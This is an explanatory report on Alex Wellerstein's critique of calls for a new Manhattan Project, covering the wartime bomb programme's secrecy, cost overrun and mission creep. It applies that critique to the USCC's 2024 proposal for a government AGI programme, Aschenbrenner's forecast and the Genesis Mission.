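# Alex Wellerstein's critique of calls for a new Manhattan Project, and its application to AGI

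## What was the Manhattan Project, and what do calls for another one mean?

The Manhattan Project was the US-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Army ran it from late 1942, with British and Canadian partners, and in August 1945 American aircraft dropped two of its bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its name has since become shorthand for a big, fast, government-funded push to solve a hard technical problem, and people now call for "a Manhattan Project for" cancer, solar power or cybersecurity. Alex Wellerstein, an American historian of nuclear weapons, has objected to such calls since 2012. He argues that the people making them forget that the wartime programme was secret, barely overseen and far over budget, and that its purpose changed along the way.

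Calls for a new Manhattan Project now extend to artificial intelligence. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress but cannot set up programmes, recommended a Manhattan Project-like effort to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). This report uses AGI as the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) does, to mean AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive tasks.

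### From fission to Hiroshima

Historians and museums disagree about when the project began. The Nuclear Museum's *The Manhattan Project* (2017) starts in 1938, with the discovery of nuclear fission in Germany. In a 2019 article for the Encyclopedia of the History of Science, Wellerstein reserves the name for the weapons-production programme of late 1942 and excludes the earlier research. The choice of start date affects how the project looks, because fear of a Nazi bomb drove the early work. Officials at times found it useful to stress the continuity between the research and the production programme, because that fear was easier to defend than the reasons for the later stages.

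In the winter of 1938–39, Otto Hahn, Fritz Strassmann, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. If each split also frees more than one new neutron on average, the reaction can multiply, and by early 1939 physicists saw that this might make an explosive. That year, at the urging of the Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt asking the government to look into fission. In response, Roosevelt set up a small Uranium Committee inside the National Bureau of Standards to find out whether reactors or bombs were feasible. By 1941 the Americans had concluded that reactors were probably feasible, but that bombs would probably take more effort than they were worth in this war.

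British scientists changed that answer. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, had calculated that a bomb needed much less enriched uranium than others believed, though their estimate was too low. A British government group, the MAUD Committee, took up their work and concluded that building a bomb was too big an undertaking for wartime Britain but feasible for the United States. It sent its report to the United States in 1941, but the chairman of the Uranium Committee failed to pass it on. That summer, the British sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to find out why nothing was happening. He bypassed the committee and directly persuaded several leading American scientists, including Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's civilian office for wartime research.

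Bush took control of the fission work and sped it up. By the summer of 1942 he was recommending a crash programme, meaning an effort that accepts high cost, waste and risk of failure to finish quickly. Roosevelt agreed, and the Army Corps of Engineers came in to build the plants. The Corps names its districts after places, so the new organisation, first headquartered on Broadway in Manhattan, became the Manhattan Engineer District.

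The Army, under Brigadier General Leslie Groves, pursued two bomb materials at once. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the rare fissile form of uranium from the common one, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. Its staff had planned a simple design that shoots one piece of material into another down a gun barrel, but in the summer of 1944 they found that plutonium from the reactors would go off too early in it. The laboratory reorganised around a much harder method, which used shaped explosives to crush a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. It tested that design in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered on 14 August. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from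 the Army in January 1947.

In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein told Katja Grace that the Einstein letter mattered little, though popular accounts usually treat it as the start of the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt's adviser Alexander Sachs already knew about fission and was steering the president towards it. Wellerstein suspects that if the Uranium Committee had never existed, another part of the government would have set up a similar one, perhaps the Naval Research Laboratory, which was already looking into the subject. He calls the British report the "real turning point" and says the person who mattered most was probably Bush, who had the power to turn a small investigation into a production programme.

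Wellerstein admitted that the counterfactual was speculative. The committee may, for instance, have kept scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work. He also described his interpretations as stronger than usual, though not very controversial among serious historians. The chronology is firmer evidence. The bomb programme began three years after the letter, and in between the American experts had more or less talked themselves out of building one.

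### How big it was

The project cost about $2 billion in 1945 dollars, which Wellerstein put at $30–50 billion in 2019 dollars. Monthly figures from Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's history of the Atomic Energy Commission, which a reader posted under one of Wellerstein's articles, add up to $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 and $2.2 billion by the end of 1946. The B-29 bomber cost about $3 billion, so the bomb was not the most expensive American weapons project of the war.

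The rate of spending best shows the jump from research to production. By Wellerstein's account, the US government spent around $15 million on fission research from 1939 to 1941. In 1944 the Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day, or the earlier sum about every six days. The $15 million may cover a somewhat longer period, because Hewlett and Anderson list that amount under August 1942 and, according to a note on Wellerstein's own graph of the costs, the August 1942 figure includes all previous spending. If so, the early rate of spending was lower and the contrast is slightly greater.

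Staff numbers rose just as steeply. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took a peak of 125,310 employees, in June 1944, from a once-secret Army report on personnel. But turnover was high. Construction at Hanford lost a fifth of its workers a month on average, many of them to illness, other jobs or the miserable conditions. A graph in the same report shows about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. To find the wartime share, Wellerstein assumed that the project replaced about 17% of its workforce each month, a rate that roughly reproduced the total, and then subtracted everyone who joined after August 1945. That left about 485,000, which he rounded to half a million, or nearly 1% of the American civilian labour force. The estimate counts hires more than people, since a worker who quit one site and joined another would count twice.

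Those workers were spread over several hundred sites. More than two dozen universities took part, and a former playhouse in Dayton, Ohio, produced radioactive polonium without the neighbours' knowledge. Oak Ridge alone used about 1% of the country's electricity. In 1943 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization and was sceptical of the project, cited figures showing that it used more than half of the Army's construction labour and steel. The production phase lasted two and a half years, and no other country's nuclear weapons programme has been as fast.

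### "A Manhattan Project for X"

People invoke the Manhattan Project for that record of size and speed. The Department of Energy (2010), whose weapons laboratories descend from the project, described it in an official history as the organisational model for American "big science" in the later twentieth century. In *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2012) tried to describe what people calling for another one seem to have in mind. Someone gathers all the experts on a subject and gives them nearly unlimited resources. The experts follow every lead, even when the work is redundant, and everyone expects good results in three to five years.

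Wellerstein collected calls for new Manhattan Projects through a Google Alert for the words "Manhattan Project". In two weeks in the spring of 2012, he found calls for projects on renewable energy, bird flu, autism, fertiliser, nuclear fusion and cancer. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) adds AIDS, thorium reactors, global warming, cybersecurity, nutritional supplements and a plan to protect Manhattan itself from rising seas. He never published a tally, and his impressions of how often such calls appeared vary from more or less every day in 2012 to almost every week in 2013.

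For the longer history, Wellerstein used Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often a phrase appears in the books Google has scanned, relative to the amount of text. He searched American English for "a Manhattan Project for" and "a new Manhattan Project". Both phrases were rare during the Cold War and started to become more common only after the Soviet Union fell.

This is decent evidence that the expression became more common in print, but of little else. The tool matches strings of characters, so it counts demands for a new Manhattan Project together with mockery of those demands. Wellerstein pointed out that the shorter string "a Manhattan Project" shows a similar trend but also picks up phrases like "a Manhattan Project veteran". Books leave out most speeches, bills and newspaper columns, and some calls use other words. For example, neither of his searches would match the USCC's "Manhattan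 Project-like program". The timing doesn't explain the rise either. The name may have become easier to use lightly once the fear of nuclear war receded, but the chart can't test that.

*Why We Don't Want a Manhattan Project*, Kanellos's objection from the clean-energy business, traces calls for an energy Manhattan Project to a 2004 interview with Craig Barrett, then head of the chipmaker Intel. The physicist Steven Chu repeated the call in a speech a few months later, and after that Kanellos heard it everywhere.

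People were calling for a Manhattan Project for AI well before the USCC's report. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina found such calls already "thick on the ground". Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had made one in the Washington newspaper The Hill. Ron Brachman, a former programme director at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, had said that a Manhattan Project was probably needed. Martin and Halina add that people commonly used the analogy for the AGI work of DeepMind, a private company. More recently, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race itself "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. So the label has covered a company's research, a proposed government programme and a contest between countries. Someone who hears it can tell that the speaker wants urgency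 and money, but learns very little about who would run the effort or check on it.

### Wellerstein, and what he has said about AI

Wellerstein earned his doctorate in the history of science at Harvard in 2010, with a dissertation on American nuclear secrecy. After three years at the American Institute of Physics, he moved in 2014 to the Stevens Institute of Technology, where he is an associate professor. His best-known work is NUKEMAP, a website where anyone can simulate a nuclear explosion over a chosen place. He has written *Restricted Data: The Nuclear Secrecy Blog* since 2011. In 2021 he published a history of nuclear secrecy in the United States, also called *Restricted Data*, and in 2025 a book on President Truman and the bomb. In an e-mail interview with Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, Wellerstein said that he strongly prefers original documents and habitually checks whether they contain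 what other historians have quoted from them.

His case against the slogan is a small part of this output. The April 2012 blog post is short and deliberately provocative. The November 2013 essay is the fullest version, with footnotes to the wartime archives, and was published by the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans founded. The 2019 encyclopedia article returns to the complaint in its last paragraph. A blogger took up the argument in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project to the Manhattan Project*, and the historian Joseph Martin cited the 2012 post in a book review, *Demystifying Manhattan* (2021).

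People who worry about advanced AI have sought Wellerstein out more than once. Grace interviewed him for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, which was studying earlier attempts to prevent a predicted technological danger. Szilard seemed a good example because he had filed a secret patent on the chain reaction years before anyone knew of fission. But the patent achieved little, Wellerstein said, because it relied on a nuclear process that nobody had yet found, and in 1934 there was no good reason to think the idea would work. Szilard's campaign to stop physicists publishing on chain reactions mattered more. Frédéric Joliot published in France anyway, but the campaign got scientists used to reviewing papers for security, and that practice grew into the project's secrecy system.

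In February 2017 Wellerstein lectured on secrecy and the control of technology at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, including AI. His CV also lists a 2019 talk for the National Academies on lessons from nuclear history for governing technology, and a 2023 lecture on controlling sensitive technology to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and nuclear risk, gave him $20,000 in 2016 and $145,000 for 2023–25, both for tools to model nuclear attacks.

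Wellerstein has made no known public statement about AGI, the USCC's recommendation or any other plan for an AI Manhattan Project. His CV, which runs to February 2026, lists no title on AI among its selected articles and talks, and the subject does not come up in the interview with Thomas that May. He may well have discussed it in lectures, where the 2017 and 2023 topics would have invited the question. In print, he criticized calls for Manhattan Projects in general, at a time when the usual examples were cancer and solar power. Applying his argument to AGI is an inference that other people have to make and defend.

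## Why does Wellerstein think it a poor model?

In his 2013 essay, Wellerstein asks what a call for a new Manhattan Project would mean if people took it seriously. He begins with secrecy, a policy he thinks affected everything else about the project. Most of his other complaints follow from it.

Wellerstein's first objection is that public calls for a new Manhattan Project contradict themselves. Nobody publicly demanded the original. Well-connected insiders lobbied for it in private, and the project's security staff would have silenced anyone who called for an atomic bomb in public. Calling for a Manhattan Project, Wellerstein wrote in 2012, makes "about as much sense as ordering up your own surprise party". The argument is weak because a government could answer a public call by starting a secret programme, but the rest of his case doesn't depend on it.

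### Keeping Congress out

General Groves relied on compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information needed for their task. At Oak Ridge, operators watched dials and adjusted them without knowing that they were steering streams of uranium ions or making fuel for a weapon. Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that its goal was an atomic weapon, according to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's (2021) review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*.

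The project had many other ways of keeping secrets. In his reply to a discussion of the book by Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, Wellerstein named fences, code names, background checks, press censorship, deliberate misinformation and a "black budget" (money that officials spend without accounting for it in public), among others. He added that the reasons for secrecy kept changing. At first, physicists hoped to stop Nazi scientists from thinking about chain reactions. Later, officials wanted to keep Congress ignorant so that it would not shut the project down.

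Wellerstein's evidence for the exclusion of Congress includes a document of 16 December 1942, in which Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that having to defend a request for funds before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The early money therefore came from discretionary funds that the president controlled. Members of Congress noticed that something was absorbing scarce resources, and several tried to investigate, most famously Senator Harry Truman. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to raise the matter on the floor of the House unless officials told him the secret, but he eventually backed down. Officials later told a few legislators, whose job was to approve more money and keep their colleagues quiet. Shapin reports that, as the bomb neared completion, Groves counted seven members of Congress who officially knew about it. Truman learned the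 secret only when Roosevelt's death made him president.

Wartime secrecy was a real reason to avoid a public hearing, but Wellerstein thinks the bomb's backers had another. Replying to a reader under his 2012 post, he argued that the bomb was a huge gamble that was unlikely to succeed, and that its backers needed secrecy because the project could not have survived real scrutiny. Shapin likewise writes that the people in charge feared politicians would think the bomb was a boondoggle. The line Wellerstein quotes from Bush mentions only secrecy, so it doesn't establish this second motive by itself. The practice outlived the war. Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, started from a complaint by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that taxpayers still did not know the exact cost of the American nuclear complex.

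### Five times the estimate

In the same December letter, Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million. The project spent five times that, about $2 billion, and Wellerstein argues that secrecy hid the overrun. The schedule slipped too. According to Wellerstein's 2019 encyclopedia article, Bush and his colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard, believed in June 1942 that weapons would be ready by 1944. By December they expected six bombs in the first half of 1945. The project tested its first in mid-July and had made three by the end of the summer.

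Secrecy hid the overrun but caused little of it. Nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work on an industrial scale, so the Army built two enormous plants in parallel, one using magnetic fields and the other forcing uranium gas through porous barriers. Together they took 52% of the project's money. Neither did the whole job, so engineers fed the uranium through three plants in sequence. The first, which used heat, raised the fissile share from 0.72% to 0.86%, the gas plant raised it to 23%, and the magnetic plant raised it to an average of 84%.

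An open programme with the same deadline might have spent just as much, but Congress would have had to approve the extra $1.6 billion and could have asked whether the bomb was still worth the money. Wellerstein argued in 2012 that the planners inside the project had invested so much that they could hardly discuss stopping, even if the original reason for the work no longer applied.

### From Germany to Japan

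The Manhattan Project began because American scientists feared that Germany was building a bomb. The Germans never committed the resources for a production programme, and by late 1944, when serious planning to use the American bomb began, project officials were more or less convinced that Germany posed no atomic threat. Wellerstein says the American bomb was originally a deterrent. As the work went on, planners came to assume that they would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any, and they shifted their attention from Germany to Japan. This is his main example of mission creep, a gradual change of purpose that nobody openly decides on.

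Technical decisions also narrowed the choice of target. According to the 2019 article, people at first imagined several uses for the bomb, including an attack on the Japanese naval base at Truk. Many small design choices then produced a weapon that made sense mainly against a large city. The Target Committee, a group of officers and scientists that met three times in the spring of 1945, agreed that the bomb would not be effective against a small or purely military target.

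A committee of scientists at the University of Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, tried to reopen the question with a report opposing a first strike on a city. As Gizmodo summarises it, the Franck Report warned that other countries would build their own bombs and that the United States would respond by making more. It urged the government either to demonstrate the weapon on a deserted island or to keep it secret forever. The government's Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use and its aftermath, considered the report, but a scientific panel that included Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, advised against a demonstration. Leo Szilard also tried to raise questions of policy, but the military chain of command blocked him. In 2013 Wellerstein wrote that nobody in power took the Chicago proposals seriously. His 2019 account is milder and probably fairer, since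 it says that the Interim Committee considered the report and that influential scientists opposed it.

Wellerstein's two accounts also differ on the bomb's original purpose, and so on how far that purpose drifted. In the 2013 essay, the bomb began as a deterrent and became a weapon for first use. In 2019 he wrote that when Roosevelt approved the production programme, the aim was to have usable weapons before the war ended, and nobody had yet discussed how to use them. If so, the Army never had a settled policy of deterrence to abandon. Fear of Germany did make the work urgent, though, and it stayed urgent after that fear had gone. A few officials seem to have set a policy where none existed, without much debate, rather than reversed an existing one.

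Wellerstein makes a similar complaint about planning for the postwar world. The Secretary of War appointed the Interim Committee only in May 1945. Its main postwar work was to approve a publicity strategy and draft a domestic law, which gave the military so much control that Congress rejected it almost immediately. The committee gave only vague thought to international politics. So the United States came out of the war with no coherent policy on atomic energy. Many policymakers believed that there was a single atomic "secret" and that the American monopoly would last. The weapons programme languished until the late 1940s.

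Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer did think much further ahead. The 2019 article shows that all three foresaw secret arms races and far more powerful weapons. They hoped for international control, and believed that a horrifying first use of the bomb would persuade the world to accept it. That was a theory about how governments would react, and hardly anyone outside their circle had a chance to dispute it.

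Chance also did much to shape the rules for peacetime secrecy. Early in 1946, while a congressional committee was working on the new atomic law, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, notes that without this leak, Congress might never have created "restricted data", the special legal category for nuclear secrets.

### What the secrecy achieved

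Despite all this secrecy, Soviet spies got deep into the project. The Axis powers learned little, but Wellerstein attributes this mostly to their weak intelligence work in the United States, where they missed several prominent leaks. In WQXR's *Manhattan Project*, he describes a wartime newspaper story that included guesses about poison gas and a single big explosive. Some of the guesses were close enough to the truth to upset the project's security staff. According to Jonathan Hunt in the roundtable, Groves later admitted to Congress that his censors had been better at stopping leaks to the press, allied nations and legislators than at catching spies.

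The most important wartime spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. Estimates of how much the spies helped differ widely. Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, two of the roundtable's reviewers, read *Restricted Data* as showing that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb little, if at all. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* cites the historian Richard Rhodes's estimate that the Soviets saved about two years by learning details of the bomb's design and of a fault that can stall reactors. Wellerstein told D’Agostino (2021) that the Soviets used Fuchs's information to coordinate their research and check their own results, not as a blueprint, and that they still had to build the factories.

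The wartime system looks bad on either estimate. If Rhodes is right, security failed against the rival that mattered most after the war, and if the spies made little difference, the secrets weren't worth the effort of guarding them. But failing to stop some spies doesn't show that secrecy was useless, since nobody knows how quickly the Soviets would have moved with full access. Wellerstein gave D'Agostino the best argument for nuclear secrecy in general: it may slow a country down and allow time for diplomacy. He thought the argument reasonable but hard to support with evidence. In *Restricted Data* he is much less confident than in the 2013 essay, and admits that he still doesn't know whether nuclear secrecy works.

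### Factories more than laboratories

Wellerstein also objects that the Manhattan Project was mainly an industrial effort, whereas people who call for a new one usually picture a gathering of brilliant scientists. The Army and large companies such as DuPont built factories for materials that nobody had ever produced in quantity. The factory sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford consumed about 80% of the money and Los Alamos only 4%, so copying only the gathering of experts would leave out most of what the wartime government paid for. Even at Los Alamos, physicists were only about as numerous as chemists, metallurgists or engineers.

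In Scientific American, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar argued that the Manhattan Project had a well-defined goal because physicists had worked out the essential theory of fission by the summer of 1942. He contrasted it with the government's effort to map the brain, where scientists still lacked the basic understanding needed to set such a goal. Wellerstein's essay stresses how the bomb's purpose drifted and doesn't make Jogalekar's argument. Both can be right, because the engineers could know what to build while officials changed their minds about what it was for. But Jogalekar makes the technical side sound more settled than it was. As late as 1944, trouble with plutonium forced Los Alamos to develop a kind of explosives engineering that had hardly any precedent.

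### Did secrecy buy speed?

An admirer of the project could accept most of this history and reply that secrecy and limited oversight allowed the bomb to be built in time. Wellerstein's own work supports this reply. Roosevelt approved the programme on Bush's advice, apparently without consulting anyone else. Wellerstein argues in the 2019 article that if more people had taken part in the decision, it is easy to imagine them delaying or stopping the work. A delay of a few months could have meant no bomb before the war ended.

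In early 1942 German Army Ordnance reviewed the prospects for a bomb and judged it technically feasible but too expensive and too slow to build. It settled for a small reactor programme. American experts had been leaning towards a similar conclusion until the British intervened. Officials who carefully review a very expensive project with a small chance of success will often reject it, and they may be right to, given what they know at the time.

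Hiding the project from Congress protected its funding, but restricting what its scientists could tell each other seems to have slowed the work. Scientists had feared from the start that secrecy would "gut the scientific process", as Wellerstein puts it in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* Some participants later blamed excessive secrecy for the poor progress of the early fission research. Oppenheimer argued to Groves that technical progress depended on free discussion between researchers in different fields. He won the argument, Shapin writes, and set up regular meetings at Los Alamos where the heads of research divisions shared their problems.

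The treatment of the British shows the same conflict. In December 1942 Conant urged Bush to stop giving them most of the project's information, partly because secrecy would then be easier to maintain. Churchill persuaded Roosevelt to cooperate fully instead. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, observes that Conant was right about the security risk, since Fuchs arrived with the British delegation. But Conant was wrong to think the British had little to offer, since their delegation, including Fuchs, made major contributions to the bomb. Excluding them would have kept out the most damaging spy but might well have delayed the weapon.

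The objection from speed partly succeeds. It explains why Bush and Roosevelt avoided Congress, and Wellerstein can't claim, and doesn't, that they would have had a bomb by August 1945 with ordinary oversight. His point was that a gamble of this kind is a bad pattern for investment in science. In his reply to the angry reader, he said he was not arguing about whether the United States should have built or dropped the bomb. On this reading, his critique implies that if the project's speed came from escaping scrutiny, a government that copies it must either give up scrutiny or accept a slower programme.

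The dilemma doesn't cover every fault on Wellerstein's list. Debating the use of the bomb would have taken some time from a few senior people, but it needn't have held up construction at Oak Ridge. The Chicago scientists wrote their report while the work was still going on, but they lacked influence. Planning for the postwar world could also have started earlier. The overrun is harder to separate from the speed, because the Army saved time by paying for rival methods at once. In their haste, Hanford's managers also dealt with radioactive waste by temporary means, expecting to do it properly when they had more time. Their successors did the same for decades, and Hanford became known as the most contaminated site in the country.

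The value of speed also changed during the war. In 1942 a delay might have meant facing a Nazi bomb. By late 1944 officials no longer believed in that danger, and an outside body could reasonably have asked why the project was still so urgent. Defenders would answer that Japan was still fighting and that a shorter war would save lives. Historians disagree about how far the bombs brought about Japan's surrender, because the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan in the same week. The objection from speed is therefore a much stronger defence of starting the project than of rushing to finish it.

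The Manhattan Project is also only one case. Wellerstein's claim that wider consultation might have stopped the bomb is an informed guess about events that didn't happen. Because the gamble succeeded, people tend to forget how unlikely success was. One success is little evidence of how often a government would do well by exempting a crash programme from review.

### Other models

Wellerstein looks for a better national triumph to invoke and finds a problem with each candidate. The War on Cancer produced much knowledge, and many cancers are now treatable, but cancer still kills so many people that the programme looks like a failure. The Human Genome Project combined government laboratories, universities and companies. It gave researchers new tools and methods, but the genome itself had few immediate uses. He also expects the commercialisation of biology to raise serious ethical problems.

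In 2012 Wellerstein called Apollo probably the more realistic model, saying that its costs and timescale were more plausible and that it was compatible with democratic institutions. Many Americans at the time of the moon landings saw them as extravagant propaganda while the country faced unrest at home, and public interest faded once the astronauts had got there. Still, he considers even Apollo's worst aspects far tamer than the tens of thousands of deaths that resulted from the Manhattan Project.

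Apollo is also his most useful example on the question of speed. The United States ran it as a race against the Soviet Union, with a public goal and money from Congress, and reached the moon in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set the target. The production phase of the Manhattan Project took two and a half years. The two tasks were too different for this gap to measure how much oversight slows a project, but Apollo shows that a government can run a large technological race in the open. Wellerstein would consider the wartime model, despite its faults, only against a danger comparable to the feared Nazi bomb.

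## Would a government AGI programme share the features he criticises?

Most of the calls Wellerstein collected were slogans with little plan behind them. But the USCC formally recommended specific actions to Congress, so its proposal can be compared more closely with the wartime programme.

### What the commission proposed

The USCC submitted its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners had approved, on 19 November 2024. The commissioners considered ten of its 32 recommendations especially important. The first was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

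The commissioners proposed that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress would also tell the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to the goods that AI development needs. This is the highest defence-priority rating, and suppliers must fill DX orders before all others. The commissioners didn't specify a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the programme. They also didn't say whether the work would be secret or who would own the results.

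The recommendation comes from the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which argues that the country leading in key technologies will tip the balance of power. It also lists the inefficiency of state-directed innovation among China's weaknesses. That is in tension with a call for a state-funded race, though the commissioners wanted to pay private firms rather than replace them.

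One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios in February 2025 that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, but added that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". He cited both Apollo and the Manhattan Project as cases where the government had contracted with industry to reach a goal, whereas Wellerstein treats the two as rival models.

### What became of it

Congress has passed no known law that creates or funds the programme. At the time of Kuiken's interview, members were busy with a large budget bill. They have considered AI legislation since then. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of active bills, includes proposals on consumer protection and restrictions on AI developers, among other subjects.

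None of the ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* publicly repeats the call for an AGI programme. One asks for a "Quantum First" national goal for 2030, with applications in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. Another concerns competition with China in advanced technology, but the commissioners put it in a classified annex, so the public can't tell whether it involves AGI.

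The idea persists. A commission paper of March 2026, *Two Loops*, still used the 2024 definition of AGI. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI technology, from chips to models. According to Radio Free Asia's summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), its 30 recommendations include independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, before their use in sensitive settings. Another would make exporters of advanced AI chips to China prove that the sales don't use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. The summary mentions no AGI programme. Kuiken and Randall Schriver, who defended the 2024 proposal to Axios, are now the commission's vice chair and chair.

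### A forecast and a science programme

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had described a more literal Manhattan Project before the commission reported. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he forecast that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to join more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might remain separate, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do when they work for the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner was mainly making a prediction, but he also thought a government project would be better than trusting a start-up with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

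The Genesis Mission is the only one of the three that exists. The executive order that launched it on 24 November 2025 compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but it is a programme for using AI in science. Its stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. According to the Institute for Progress, a science policy think tank, the programme has two parts. The Department of Energy is building a shared platform of data, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories. It has also set 26 challenges, such as speeding up fusion energy and predicting water supplies, most of which grew out of projects already under way at its 17 national laboratories.

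| | Manhattan Project | USCC proposal | Aschenbrenner's forecast | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Existence and purpose both secret | Public proposal; rules for the work left open | Researchers at a secure site | Public programme with some nuclear weapons work |
| Congress | Excluded at first, with a few members told later | Would create and fund it | Would appropriate the money | Controls new funding |
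| Budget | About $2 billion, five times the estimate | No figure | Trillions of dollars | Hundreds of millions of dollars so far |
| Ownership | Government plants, many under private contractors | Private firms under contract; rights to the results left open | Close partnership, form uncertain | National laboratories with company partners |
| Goal | An atomic bomb | AGI | Superintelligence | 26 challenges and a platform |

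### Secrecy and Congress

Wellerstein objects mainly to secrecy, and the USCC's proposal differs most from the original Manhattan Project in this respect. Bush kept the bomb project secret from Congress, whereas the USCC publicly asked Congress to set up and fund its programme. If Congress did so, members would at least know that the programme existed and what it was for.

An AGI programme that began publicly could still become secret. Officials who wanted to keep a lead over China would have a reason to classify research results, and Aschenbrenner expects them to do so. A programme can hide its methods from the public and still answer to committees of Congress, but the Manhattan Project was hidden from both. In 2013, Wellerstein suggested that some of the National Security Agency's newly revealed surveillance programmes might match the Manhattan Project in scope and secrecy. Nothing in the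 USCC's text would prevent an AGI programme from becoming similarly secret after a public vote.

The multiyear contracts would also weaken oversight, though much less than a black budget would. Congress usually decides on spending every year, which gives members a regular chance to cut a programme they have come to doubt. A contract that runs for several years takes away some of those chances, and the government may have to pay to cancel it.

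The Genesis Mission, a self-described successor to the Manhattan Project, has had to ask for money openly. President Trump launched it by executive order, and the Department of Energy paid for most of the early work from its regular budget and funds that its laboratories control. This slightly resembles Roosevelt's use of discretionary money, except that Congress knew about it. The administration then requested $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum technology, which would support the mission and build supercomputers for it. The request faced the kind of congressional review that Vannevar Bush wanted the bomb project to avoid. When the Institute for Progress wrote about it in 2026, the House had signalled that it would refuse the money and the Senate was still deciding.

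Wellerstein's complaint about cost is harder to apply. The department had awarded $320 million for the Genesis platform and offered another $294 million to teams working on the challenges. Together, these sums are only 1–2% of what the Manhattan Project cost in 2019 dollars. The commissioners gave no cost estimate for the USCC's programme, so nobody can say whether it would run over budget. Bush did give Roosevelt an estimate, though it was far too low.

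### Who would own it

Kuiken was partly right that the Manhattan Project consisted of contracts with industry. The USCC also had more than the scientists in mind, since it wanted to pay for data centres and cloud computing as well as AI research.

But the Army's contractors made something with no civilian buyers, in government-owned plants. AI companies already own the models and most of the computers, and they sell their products to the public. The Institute for Progress notes that industry has invested more than $100 billion in new data centres, far more than the government can match. It advises the Energy Department to consider coordinating this work and reducing its risks instead of trying to lead it alone. At least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, have signed agreements to join the Genesis Mission. They are expected to contribute computing power,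 expertise or other help in return for access to the department's data and facilities.

Martin and Halina made much the same point about ownership in 2019. The war let the government put most of the relevant experts to work on a single goal, while AI researchers work for competing companies that want to make a profit. Martin and Halina thought many supporters of an AI Manhattan Project would be appalled to see experts taken from their jobs and shut away in a remote laboratory. Aschenbrenner's forecast is similar, although he expects the researchers to go willingly. Martin and Halina also thought no single AI effort matched the Manhattan Project's funding. That was true at the time, but private spending has since overtaken the project's funding.

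Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI to the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and governments later had to regulate. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, also emphasises the role of private business. He quotes his own Financial Times article, in which he contrasts the wartime "ascetic bombmakers" with an AI boom driven by "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". But he distrusts familiar comparisons, arguing that people reach for history when they are uncertain and usually choose a story with a reassuring end. The grid is a reassuring story too, so his warning would seem to apply to Martin and Halina's comparison.

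Wellerstein thinks the bomb's planners had invested too much to consider stopping. With AI, investors have created similar pressure before the government has started any AGI programme. Tooze cites Esteban Actis, who wrote that the American economy would hardly have noticed if Roosevelt had stopped the bomb project in 1942, whereas halting the AI boom in 2026 would bring the economy down. The claim about AI is a bold forecast, and Tooze himself makes a more modest point, that closing the Manhattan Project wouldn't have crashed the stock market. Large federal contracts would probably add to the pressure, since companies would come to rely on the income. Unlike with the Manhattan Project, outsiders can see this pressure and argue about it, as Tooze does.

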